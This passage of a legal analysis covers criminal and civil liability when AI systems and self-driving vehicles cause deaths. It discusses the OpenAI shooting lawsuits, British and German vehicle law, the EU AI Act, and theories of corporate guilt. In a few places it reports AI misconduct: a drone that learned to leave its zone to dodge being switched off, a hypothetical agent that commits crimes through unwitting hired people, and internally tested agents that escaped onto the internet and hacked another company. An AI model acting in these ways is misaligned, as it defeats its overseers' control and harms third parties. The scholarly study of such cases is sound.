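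One of the claims Chabba's family makes is negligent entrustment, which normally applies to people who give something dangerous to someone they should know is likely to misuse it, such as a car to a drunk driver. The claim would fit the Tumbler Ridge case better, because OpenAI had identified Van Rootselaar as a risk. Chabba's family says the system neither flagged nor escalated Ikner's conversations, so they would have to show that it should have.

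OpenAI denies responsibility. Schneider (2026), in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*, quotes spokeswoman Kate Waters as saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage illegal activity. This is a reasonable argument about causation if Ikner could have found the same facts in minutes with a search engine. It is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI should have noticed the pattern, because questions that look harmless individually may not look harmless together.

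In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. On 1 June the state sued the company and Altman in civil court, alleging that they had failed to warn users of ChatGPT's dangers and had marketed it as safe. On 28 September Uthmeier asked the judge in that case to halt the development of new OpenAI models until the company adds more safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

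### "If ChatGPT were a person"

Announcing the criminal investigation, Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) bases the legal theory on Florida law, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it, if the crime is committed or attempted.

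The summary leaves out the mens rea. Florida's standard jury instruction requires the helper to have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and to have said or done something intended to assist or encourage it. A university employee who tells a visitor when the student union is busiest, and whose visitor then commits murder there, could be guilty only if the employee wanted the killing to happen. So a person who gave the same answers as ChatGPT would not necessarily be guilty.

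Even if a human in ChatGPT's place would have been guilty, OpenAI would not necessarily be, because ChatGPT is neither an employee nor a senior manager whose guilt could count as the company's. Prosecutors would need to show that someone at OpenAI intended Ikner's crime, and it is very unlikely that anyone did.

Manslaughter by culpable negligence would be a more realistic charge. In Florida this covers a course of conduct that the defendant must have known, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or great bodily harm. Prosecutors could try to prove that OpenAI's managers knew users were planning attacks with ChatGPT and kept inadequate safeguards anyway. Ikner's own decision to shoot would still be an obstacle. Knowing that some user will eventually become violent is also about as weak a basis for the charge as the engineer's knowing that a robot's detector will eventually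 miss somebody.

The state subpoenaed OpenAI for all its policies and training materials on threats of harm and on reporting crimes from March 2024 to April 2026, including the date of every change. These could show which risks the company had recognised and whether it followed its own rules. The state also asked for organisation charts from three dates, the last being the day of the shooting, and a list of all employees who worked on ChatGPT. Prosecutors could use these to work out who was responsible for the safeguards and whether that person was senior enough to represent the company.

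No charges against OpenAI appear to have followed. In September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a law that would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (Espy (2026), in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). This suggests he doubts that existing law would support a prosecution, although he may only want an easier charge for future cases.

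### Who knew enough at OpenAI

If the plaintiffs are right about Tumbler Ridge, a manager read the investigators' reasons for calling the police and refused to do so. That manager would have known everything important that the investigators knew. Prosecutors considering a manslaughter charge would therefore not need to combine what different employees knew, which the court allowed in *Bank of New England*.

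A manager who honestly concluded that the threat was not credible may have been careless, but was not reckless. Failing to call the police could be homicide only if there was a legal duty to call them, and section 22.1 of Canada's Criminal Code does not create one. The civil dispute about a duty to warn could therefore matter in a criminal case too, although a criminal court might require a more clearly established duty.

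Alternatively, the information may have lost detail as it moved up the company. For example, one reviewer might have read the messages about guns and another the messages about Van Rootselaar's mental state, while the manager saw only a two-line summary that mentioned neither in detail. Then no individual would have understood the danger, and prosecutors would need to aggregate what the employees knew to prove that OpenAI was reckless, which the rule in the *Life Care* nursing home case does not allow.

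Aggregating employees' knowledge would do little to show that OpenAI knew about the second account. The reviewers knew about the banned user, and OpenAI's servers held the new conversations, but the company says it did not know about that account until after the shooting. Like the warehouse robots' unread logs, those conversations may not count as something the company knew. In the Florida case, there would be even less knowledge to combine if, as Chabba's family alleges, the system never flagged Ikner's conversations for anyone to read.

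The most useful evidence about Tumbler Ridge would be the investigators' written recommendation, if there was one, along with a list of its recipients and any reply. It would help OpenAI if the recipients replied that the messages looked like fiction. If they instead accepted the danger but worried about publicity, their reply would support the plaintiffs' account and could justify punitive damages.

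### Could the reviewers be liable?

The California plaintiffs have sued OpenAI and Altman, not the reviewers. A reviewer who recommended calling the police would have a strong defence because they did what the job required. They would be like a warehouse monitor who presses the stop button and finds that a manager has disconnected it.

A reviewer who missed an obvious threat would be at greater legal risk. A prosecutor could argue that reviewers owe a duty to potential victims, as the English railway gatekeeper did to people using the crossing. But the gatekeeper could have closed the gate himself, while reviewers may have no authority to contact the police. They also judge strangers' ambiguous messages, often without knowing whether the user is planning a crime or writing a novel. Misjudging such a message would rarely be gross negligence. A civil plaintiff would gain little by suing a reviewer,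 since the employer has far more money and California generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur doing their jobs.

Prosecuting reviewers could also make the public less safe. Few people would want the job if an honest mistake could send them to prison, and those who took it would have good reason to report almost everyone. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. Its reviewers catch nine of the ten and wrongly report only one in every 100,000 of the others. The police would receive about 1,009 reports, only nine of them about real attackers. The other 1,000 people could face a police visit over a short story or a joke.

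Liability could also give companies a reason to avoid learning about dangers, as it might for the warehouse company that held no safety meetings. If OpenAI is liable for Tumbler Ridge only because employees read the conversations, a competitor that employs no reviewers would seem less likely to be held liable. A company could also keep its reviewers but discourage them from putting recommendations in writing. A chatbot company can choose not to read its users' conversations, whereas therapists cannot easily avoid a duty to warn by not listening to their patients.

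Courts could reduce this incentive by considering what the company should have known as well as what it knew. The Florida plaintiffs are already making that argument, so a company that reviews nothing could still be sued. A chatbot's maker also has other reasons to look for dangerous users, including its reputation. But it is much harder to prove that a company should have found a threat among millions of conversations than to prove that it ignored one its own employees had found. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the companies making money from these systems are the only ones checking their safety. If that continues, outsiders may struggle to find out what a careful review would have caught.

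## Laws that assign responsibility in advance

The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge depend on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone, which a court will have to decide after the deaths. Some legislatures have tried to settle who is responsible before an automated system kills. Britain and Germany have done so for self-driving vehicles. The European Union has made human supervision compulsory for many other AI systems and made it easier to sue developers. California has abolished one defence.

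### Who answers for a self-driving car in Britain

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the transport secretary to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is controlling it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A Tesla that needs a driver's constant attention therefore cannot be authorised, even if it drives well.

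Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, normally the manufacturer or developer. This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle stays safe and obeys traffic law. It must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and its name goes on a public register.

Some vehicles will still have someone in the driving seat. While the system is driving, that person is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. If the car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, the user is not guilty of causing death by dangerous driving. But switching the system on when the vehicle is obviously in a dangerous state is a separate crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if somebody dies as a result.

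The car can issue a transition demand for the user to take over. The government must make rules ensuring that the user can notice the demand and has enough time to respond, and that the car keeps driving safely in the meantime. The user loses the immunity when that time runs out, even if they have not taken over. But the car must also cope safely with a user who never responds. If it fails to do so and kills someone, UK law preserves the user's immunity.

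The Act also protects a user who takes over too late to undo what the car has done. For example, the car might hand over control while heading for a pedestrian. The user is not guilty of a driving offence if they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver could in that position.

These rules largely follow the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022). The commissions found no clear evidence of how long people need to resume driving, but cited reviews suggesting that ten seconds may be enough. Liang and colleagues reviewed some average takeover times that were longer, so a ten-second limit would probably be too short for some attentive users, which makes the car's ability to stop by itself very important.

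A user who relies on the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time for taking over had not run out. They will usually need the car's data to do so. A company with an interest in blaming the driver may hold much of that data, as in Michael Butler's case in Texas.

Other vehicles will have no user-in-charge. For these, a licensed operator, usually a company, has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Its employees may watch the vehicles remotely, but the Act makes the operator responsible. Anyone who runs a vehicle with neither a driver nor a licensed operator commits a crime, again with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills somebody.

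If an authorised car drives in a way that would be criminal for a human, the regulator can fine the company acting as its self-driving entity, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the vehicle's authorisation. Parliament did not create an offence of dangerous driving by software. A company that honestly releases bad software could still be charged with corporate manslaughter, but prosecutors would have to prove a gross management failure, as in any such case.

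Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates victims without proof that anyone was at fault, so the victim's family would not have to wait until someone is found responsible.

### Lying about safety

The new crimes aimed at self-driving companies mostly concern what they tell the government. Under section 24, a self-driving entity, a licensed operator or an applicant for either role commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information that the rules require. Prosecutors do not have to prove an intention to deceive, but a company can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, although a company can only be fined.

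Section 25 creates a more serious offence, with a maximum of 14 years. Prosecutors must prove that:

- The company committed the basic offence of giving false information or withholding it.
- Accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident.
- A self-driving vehicle was then involved in an incident of that kind.
- The incident killed or seriously injured someone.

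Prosecutors do not have to prove that the government would have acted on accurate information, or that the victim would then have survived. The company has a defence if it proves that its offence no longer significantly affected the risk when the incident happened, for example because it had already fixed the fault.

American prosecutors had no comparable offence to use against Boeing, whose fraud charge did not cover the deaths. Section 25 lets prosecutors connect a lie to a death without meeting the standard of certainty that led to the first acquittal of Airbus and Air France. However, it does not cover a company that tells the regulator everything but still kills someone through poor engineering.

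Under section 27, senior managers also commit the basic offence if they consent to the company's offence or connive in it. Carelessness is not enough, so a director who never asked what the company was telling the government would probably not be guilty. The definition of a senior manager resembles the one in the 2007 corporate manslaughter law.

The rules can also require a company to nominate an individual to be responsible for its safety information. If the company gives false information, the nominated individual is guilty unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. Since section 25 applies to anyone who has committed the basic offence, both the nominated individual and a manager who connived in the offence could apparently face up to 14 years in prison after a death.

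### What is in force in Britain

Most of this scheme is not yet in force. In the official text of the UK Parliament's Act, as updated to 12 June 2026, all of Part 1 still had no start date, including the offences in sections 24 and 25. Part 2, which contains the user's immunity, was also marked "prospective". In late July, Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reported that much of the Act still depended on further regulations.

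| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Existing crimes of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts expand to cover software |
| 15 May 2026 | Most of the permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses |
| 7 January 2027 | Ban on marketing unauthorised vehicles as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" |
| 2027 | The government's target for the rest, according to the UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* |

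The UK government cannot authorise any self-driving vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. A consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to the government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026).

Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) explains that the permit scheme offers the first legal way to run a commercial service in Britain without a safety driver. The government grants the permits, but in London the local transport authority must also consent. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that Europe still had no fully driverless passenger service.

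Uber and the British developer Wayve began selling rides in London on 3 September, but under the older rules for private hire cars. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible throughout the journey. If one of these cars killed a pedestrian, police would therefore investigate the driver first, as they did in Arizona.

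### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany legalised driverless vehicles in 2021 by amending its Road Traffic Act. The vehicles may operate only in areas the authorities have approved, and each needs a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off the self-driving function and approve manoeuvres. One supervisor can be responsible for several vehicles.

The law does not require the supervisor to watch the vehicle continuously. The vehicle must be able to drive without constant supervision, detect when it reaches its limits and stop in a safe place if it cannot continue. Suppose a delivery van blocks the road and a driverless shuttle could pass only by crossing a solid white line. The shuttle stops, proposes the manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor approves a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the shuttle must not carry it out.

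Section 1f of the Road Traffic Act gives the supervisor four main duties:

- Assess a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, and approve it only if it is safe.
- Switch off the self-driving function immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.
- Assess the vehicle's reports on its own technical condition and take any safety measures they require.
- Contact the passengers and take any necessary safety measures when the vehicle has made an emergency stop.

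A 2022 regulation required the supervisor to have a degree or technician's certificate in a field such as automotive, mechanical or electrical engineering, a driving licence for the type of vehicle, training from the manufacturer, and a suitable record. By comparison, the warehouse monitor might have had an hour's training on how to use the stop buttons.

Two companies usually share the remaining duties. The vehicle's keeper, which runs it and pays its costs, must maintain it and make sure somebody performs the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against hacking, offer training and formally declare that the vehicle meets the legal requirements.

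Liability for compensation follows a similar division:

| Party | When it must pay |
|---|---|
| Keeper | Whenever the vehicle's operation kills or injures someone, with few exceptions; nobody has to prove fault |
| Technical supervisor | If the supervisor was at fault, for example by approving an obviously dangerous manoeuvre |
| Manufacturer | If the vehicle was defective, or if the manufacturer was negligent |

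The keeper's liability without fault is limited to €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries caused by self-driving functions, twice the usual amount. The keeper must also buy insurance that covers the supervisor. A victim's family would normally claim from that insurer, which could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

Criminal liability is less evenly divided, because German courts cannot convict a company of a crime. A supervisor, manager or engineer can go to prison for up to five years for negligent homicide. The company can face only an administrative fine, usually after prosecutors have found that someone in its management was at fault.

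### The Tempe crash under British and German law

Rafaela Vasquez was streaming a television show while supervising Uber's test car. Neither country's new scheme would have protected her, because both treat test cars differently from approved ones.

In Britain, Uber's car would not have been authorised, and Vasquez's job was to monitor it and intervene immediately. She would therefore have been an ordinary driver in law, without the immunity of a user-in-charge. The 2023 version of the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* for trials makes the safety driver responsible for safe operation at all times. It also notes that the ban on watching unrelated screens applies while the car is driving itself. The department has since revised the rules on safety drivers, according to its page *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019).

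Prosecutors could have charged Vasquez with causing death by dangerous driving, which now carries a maximum of life imprisonment. She might therefore have received a harsher sentence than she did in Arizona.

Uber would have been easier to prosecute in Britain, mainly because under the 2007 corporate manslaughter law jurors could have considered the removal of the second operator, the poor checks on phone use and the disabled emergency braking as parts of one management failure. The British code for automated vehicle trials would also have helped the prosecution, since it makes the organiser responsible for the trial's safety and recommends a way to detect distraction. But it only asks companies to consider using a second driver, so removing one would not by itself have breached the code.

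The outcome would have been different if the car had been an authorised vehicle with Vasquez as its user-in-charge. The car alerted her only a fifth of a second before impact, too late to give her a fair chance to take over, so she would have been immune from prosecution for the death, though perhaps not for using a phone. The insurer would have compensated Herzberg's family, and the regulator would have investigated Uber.

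However, the government probably could not have authorised that car, because its software was not designed to expect pedestrians away from crossings. If Uber had obtained authorisation by concealing this, it could have been guilty of the aggravated offence under section 25, because Herzberg's death was the kind of incident that accurate information would have warned about.

In Germany, a reliable person must continuously monitor any car testing self-driving functions, either as its driver or as a technical supervisor on site. Under German law, Vasquez could have been charged with negligent homicide in either role. Prosecutors could also have charged Uber managers whose own negligence contributed to the death, but not the company itself.

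If the car had instead been an approved driverless vehicle, a supervisor in a control room would probably have been innocent. The supervisor's duty is to respond to the vehicle's signals, and Uber's software sent none until it was too late. Herzberg's family could have claimed compensation from Uber, as the vehicle's keeper, without proving fault.

| Scheme | Person supervising | Uber |
|---|---|---|
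| Britain, test car | Could face a charge of causing death by dangerous driving | Could face a charge of corporate manslaughter |
| Britain, authorised car | Immune from prosecution for the death | Regulatory penalties; a criminal charge if it misled the government or grossly mismanaged safety |
| Germany, test car | Could face a charge of negligent homicide | Compensation and possibly an administrative fine; managers could face charges |
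| Germany, approved driverless car | Probably innocent | Compensation and possibly an administrative fine; managers or engineers could face charges |

British law would thus give prosecutors a better chance of convicting the company. German law would make the company pay the family promptly, but a criminal court would still have to look for a guilty individual. If the car was approved, the court might never find one because of Sachoulidou's "problem of many hands".

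### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers a much wider range of systems. Articles 14 and 26 apply to those the Act classes as high-risk, such as AI that serves as a safety component in a gas network and AI in many medical devices. The two articles do not apply directly to cars, which have their own safety rules.

Article 14 applies to the system's provider, which in most cases is the developer. The provider must design the system so that people can supervise it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the supervisors must be able to:

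- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the system's output correctly.
- Ignore, override or reverse that output.
- Stop the system safely, for example with a stop button.

The provider builds some safeguards into the product and can leave others to the deployer. For instance, the provider of a system that controls gas pressure might build in an alarm and a manual shut-off, and state in the instructions how many people the gas company should have on duty.

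Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if the system appears to present a serious risk. A gas company would probably break the oversight requirement if its night-shift supervisor had to phone an off-duty manager for permission to close a valve.

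A breach of either article can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two. The Act does not make the breach a homicide offence or give a victim's family a right to damages.

Both articles were due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including gas networks, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A hospital whose radiologist misses a tumour next year will therefore not yet have to meet article 26's requirements.

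### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and requires each member state to change its own law. It does not apply in Britain.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or runs on a remote server. The main exception is free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. A developer can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if the developer still controlled the software and the defect was caused by an update or the lack of a safety update.

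The family must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove. If the family's evidence makes its claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets, and can require the company to present technical material in an understandable form.

If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must do the same if the family proves either of the following:

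- The product broke a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal or reasonably foreseeable use.

If the technology is too complicated for the family to prove its case even after disclosure, the family has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

Suppose the warehouse death happened in France with a robot first sold in 2027. The family could ask the developer for the detector's test results and its logs of near misses. If the developer refused a court order to produce them, the court would presume a defect, and the developer would have to prove the robot was safe. The directive deals with much of the Law Commission's concern about expensive experts and trade secrets. It also gives companies less reason to keep poor records.

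Under the directive, a developer owes full compensation for a death caused by a defect in its system, even if another person's mistake, such as a human supervisor's, contributed. The developer can try to recover some of the money from that person. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensatory damages in *Benavides*, not its 33 percent share. A victim's own carelessness can still reduce the award.

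Developers keep some defences. One is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though member states can restrict this defence. An AI developer might use it to argue that a system's behaviour was unpredictable, but the defence should be hard to establish if the developer could have found the problem by testing.

The directive is much less useful against a deployer that only bought the product. Poor staffing in the deployer's control room is not a defect in the robot, so the family would usually have to prove negligence under national law.

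In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped families sue over deaths caused by AI systems. For example, if a deployer had negligently failed to monitor a high-risk system as instructed, a court could in some cases have presumed that this failure caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. EU law therefore gives families more help with claims against the developer than with claims against the deployer.

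### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in civil cases that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. Without the law, a warehouse company might have claimed that a robot decided on its own to drive on, and that no human or company was responsible.

Even without a law that assigns responsibility in advance, blaming the machine is a weak argument, because nobody can hold a machine liable. Such a law may still save time in court and prevent jurors from assigning fault to a machine that cannot pay.

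Defendants keep their other defences. They can dispute causation, argue that the harm was not foreseeable, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. A developer could still argue that no reasonable company would have predicted the robot's mistake. This is close to the forbidden argument that the robot acted independently, but the developer must now defend its own testing and precautions.

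AB 316 has no rule for how a jury should divide the fault it might otherwise have assigned to the AI. A company's lawyers could encourage jurors to shift that fault to a human supervisor, much as Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors shifted some of it to the victim or the user.

If California law applies to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI cannot avoid liability by arguing that ChatGPT acted autonomously. OpenAI can still make its arguments about duty and causation, so this rule does not settle whether it is liable.

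### Creating someone to blame

A law that requires human oversight can make it easier to blame the human. If a company trains a supervisor, gives them a stop button and records their authority to use it, the company can cite those records after a death to argue that it did everything the law required and the supervisor failed. The compliance programme would then help create what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure.

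In Britain, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission cited research on how hard passive monitoring is. They wrote that people whose attention has wandered from a self-driving car "should not be held accountable for failing to notice problems". The commissions therefore wanted the user to be responsible only after a clear and timely request to take over.

They also rejected a German rule, separate from the one on technical supervisors, under which users of some automated cars are expected to react to "obvious circumstances" even without a request from the car. They pointed out that even attentive drivers often fail to cope with a burst tyre, and that someone listening to loud music may not hear a siren. According to TaxiPoint, the transport minister Simon Lightwood has similarly said that new legal entities will take on liability when a vehicle drives itself.

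This works well for people whom the law allows to stop watching. It does nothing for Vasquez, Tesla drivers or the drivers in London's new robotaxis, who must supervise constantly and remain fully responsible. The commissions' own evidence shows that people are bad at constant supervision. A car that cannot drive safely alone needs someone to watch it, which is a reason to keep some duty on these supervisors. But it does not justify assuming that every lapse is their fault rather than a predictable result of the job.

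German law gives the technical supervisor specific tasks and requires the vehicle to signal for help. This protects a supervisor who never received a signal, but it gives less protection to one who received six at once. In that case, the keeper would also be at fault if it had employed too few people to answer them.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act impose legal duties on companies, not on the individual supervisor. A supervisor's lack of time, training or authority can be evidence against the deployer. But neither article gives the supervisor immunity from a national homicide charge or limits how many screens a supervisor can watch. In a case like the warehouse death, the supervisor's lawyer could use a breach of article 26 to argue that the four-second lapse was not grossly negligent, but the jury would still have to agree.

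## Proposals for convicting a company when no employee is guilty

Respondeat superior makes a company liable for its employees' crimes, so prosecutors need a guilty employee. An AI system is not an employee and has no guilty mind, so it cannot fill that role. Idaho and Utah have also passed laws that rule out making AI a legal person, as Mukherjee and Chang note. Legal scholars have therefore looked for other ways to convict the company.

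Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, argued in a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that the gap gives companies a reason to automate too early, since software can do an employee's job without exposing the company to the same liability. He accepts that existing law works when an employee deliberately designs software to break the law, and that it may work when the designer was reckless or negligent and the offence requires nothing more. The gap is therefore much narrower for manslaughter, which usually requires only recklessness or gross negligence, than for crimes such as fraud, which require intention or knowledge.

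The hardest cases are those in which nobody was even negligent. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and people can't easily foresee what a system will learn on its own. *Forms of Robot Liability* describes a drone that its trainers wanted to keep inside a circle. Whenever it flew out, they switched it off and carried it back, so it learned to fly out whenever it came near the edge. If it had hit a bystander the first time it did this, the trainers could plausibly have said that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen the behavior.

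Some criminal lawyers call this a "negligence failure". A prosecutor could answer that the trainers knew something might go wrong, but that is true of every machine. After the first such flight, though, the trainers know what the drone does and can no longer claim ignorance.

AI agents could also draw in people who don't know they are helping to commit a crime. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an agent that pursues a user's lawful goal by illegal means and hires people online to do the physical work. The platform RentAHuman already lets agents hire people for such work. If the user never asked for a crime and the hired person thought they were making a delivery, neither would have a guilty mind.

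### Treating the system as an employee

Diamantis would treat some AI systems as employees. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) proposes that a company employs an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and gets substantial benefits from it. The algorithm's conduct would then count as the company's. Diamantis's *Algorithms Acting Badly* points out that companies already answer for their staff for the same two reasons.

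This supplies the act but not the guilty mind. To establish the guilty mind, Diamantis would compare the company with one that behaved the same way using people. His 2016 article *Corporate Criminal Minds* proposes that jurors look at a company as a whole and infer its state of mind from what it did and the circumstances, as they would with a person. In the warehouse, the detector misses a crouching worker about seven times a year. Jurors would imagine a company whose forklift drivers drove at crouching colleagues that often, and which kept sending them out, and might well call it reckless.

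*The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), also by Diamantis, argues that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers. The robots' unread logs of near misses could then count as the company's knowledge.

This approach is attractive because a company could not escape conviction just by replacing a driver with a machine. But the comparison can attribute to the company a state of mind that nobody in it had. A forklift driver who drives at seven colleagues has presumably seen some of them, whereas the robot failed to detect any. Darryl Slabe, whose own proposal is discussed below, objects that a pattern of harm may be hard to prove and that a first death may not be part of one. He also objects that respondeat superior ignores a company's precautions, so a careful company would be as guilty as a careless one. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis sets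 out criteria for any such scheme and finds that most of the available models fail them.

### Systems intentionality

The Australian law professor Elise Bant also looks at the company as a whole, but she does not treat its software as an agent. Bant (2025) argues in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* that a company's state of mind lies in the systems, policies and practices it actually uses, a view she calls "systems intentionality". She reasons that because systems exist to produce results, a company that runs one does so deliberately and can be taken to know the features that make it work.

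Her example is a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. An observer would conclude that the cook means to make pancakes. The cook can still prove a mistake, for instance by showing that the food processor broke, but this gets harder each time the cook repeats the recipe without correcting it. It makes no difference whether a person or a machine beats the eggs. Bant's *Catching the corporate conscience* applies the same reasoning to processes with no human steps.

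Jurors in the warehouse case would look at how the company ran the robots from day to day, with one monitor and muted alarms. If the company had run them this way for a year despite near misses, it would struggle to call the arrangement a mistake. Its directors' ignorance would not help the company either. In *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, Bant and Faugno (2024) complain that under the traditional rules, boards readily admit that they noticed nothing.

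However, a company can run robots deliberately without accepting that they will kill someone. Bant herself distinguishes intending to run a system from intending a particular result. Prosecutors would still have to persuade jurors that the arrangement showed disregard for life rather than poor organisation. The theory is also hard to apply to behaviour that a system has taught itself. Bant treats a system's default settings as evidence of the company's choices, but nobody chose to have the drone leave the circle.

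Australia's highest court gave the theory some support in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The case concerned a college whose courses were funded by government loans. The college had removed safeguards against enrolling people who were unsuitable or did not realise they were signing up. The court unanimously found that the college had acted unconscionably and that its chief executive was liable as an accessory, according to Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*.

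Justice Gordon wrote that companies "think" and act through systems. In a separate opinion, Justice Edelman reasoned that a court can find a company's state of mind without evidence about responsible individuals. Cheong explains in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* that two more of the seven judges supported Gordon's reasoning.

Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* predicted that the ruling would affect almost every kind of corporate wrongdoing, including through AI. It may, but the ruling came in a civil consumer case, and even Bant calls the court's endorsement of her theory partial. The two judges also seem to differ on which systems count. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people, while Gordon accepted that a system can grow out of everyday practice. If head office approved the single monitor but warehouse staff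 muted the alarms on their own initiative, the muting might count only under Gordon's approach.

### Corporate culture in Australia

Since the 1990s, Australia's federal Criminal Code has allowed prosecutors to look beyond individuals when proving a company's fault. Under the Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, a company has the intention, knowledge or recklessness an offence requires if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove this through the board or a senior manager, or by showing that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach or failed to maintain one that required compliance. Culture here includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices.

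These provisions cover unwritten rules, such as an understanding that nobody at the warehouse stops a robot during the holiday rush. But Bant and Faugno report that no court had decided a case under them by early 2024. One prosecution reached trial, but the judge dismissed it before it went to the jury, partly because the offence required dishonesty, which the provisions did not address. Proof of a bad culture does not clearly establish a specific state of mind. In 2022, England's Law Commission considered both corporate culture and Bant's theory of systems intentionality and recommended neither, though it thought Bant's theory might suit particular new offences.

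AI adds another obstacle to convicting a company. The Attorney-General's Department's *Division 12* explains that for most offences a company can act only through a human being. A robot's movements might therefore not count as the company's conduct, although a manager's decision to keep it running could.

The Code's separate rule on negligence fits the warehouse case better. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence* states that a company can be negligent "when viewed as a whole" even if no individual was, because the court can combine the conduct of any number of employees. A failure to get information to the right people can be evidence of that negligence. Unlike Canada's section 22.1, the rule does not also require a failing by senior officers. The rule has limited effect on homicide cases because Australian states and territories prosecute most of them under their own laws.

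### Failing to prevent harm

In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) proposes an offence that requires no guilty mind. He was responding to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. He argues that a person who did the same would have committed several crimes, but that no offence squarely fits what happened.

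His model is section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Prosecutors must prove that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The UK has similar offences for bribery and tax evasion. O'Sullivan, in *An Analysis and Critique of the Failure to Prevent Model*, explains that the model depends on an underlying crime by an associated person. An AI system cannot commit that crime, so Slabe replaces it with harm. Prosecutors would have to prove two things:

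- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute.
- The company developed and deployed the system, whether by releasing it or by using it internally.

The company would have a defence if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

Slabe's best argument is that the company should have to produce the evidence about its safeguards because it holds that evidence. The trial would then examine those safeguards in public. The offence he proposes could also apply to chatbots, because the precautions must cover systems that materially assist or encourage harm. If prosecutors could show that ChatGPT had contributed to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, for example, OpenAI would have to justify how it handled the killer's accounts.

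The risk is that a court could convict a company that was careful but could not prove it. Slabe acknowledges that this is in substance a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. Bant and Faugno worry instead that failure-to-prevent offences tend to understate blame, since a company that knowingly ran a dangerous system is convicted of the same failure as one that overlooked a risk. O'Sullivan adds that British courts still look for a human at fault when they assess a company's procedures.

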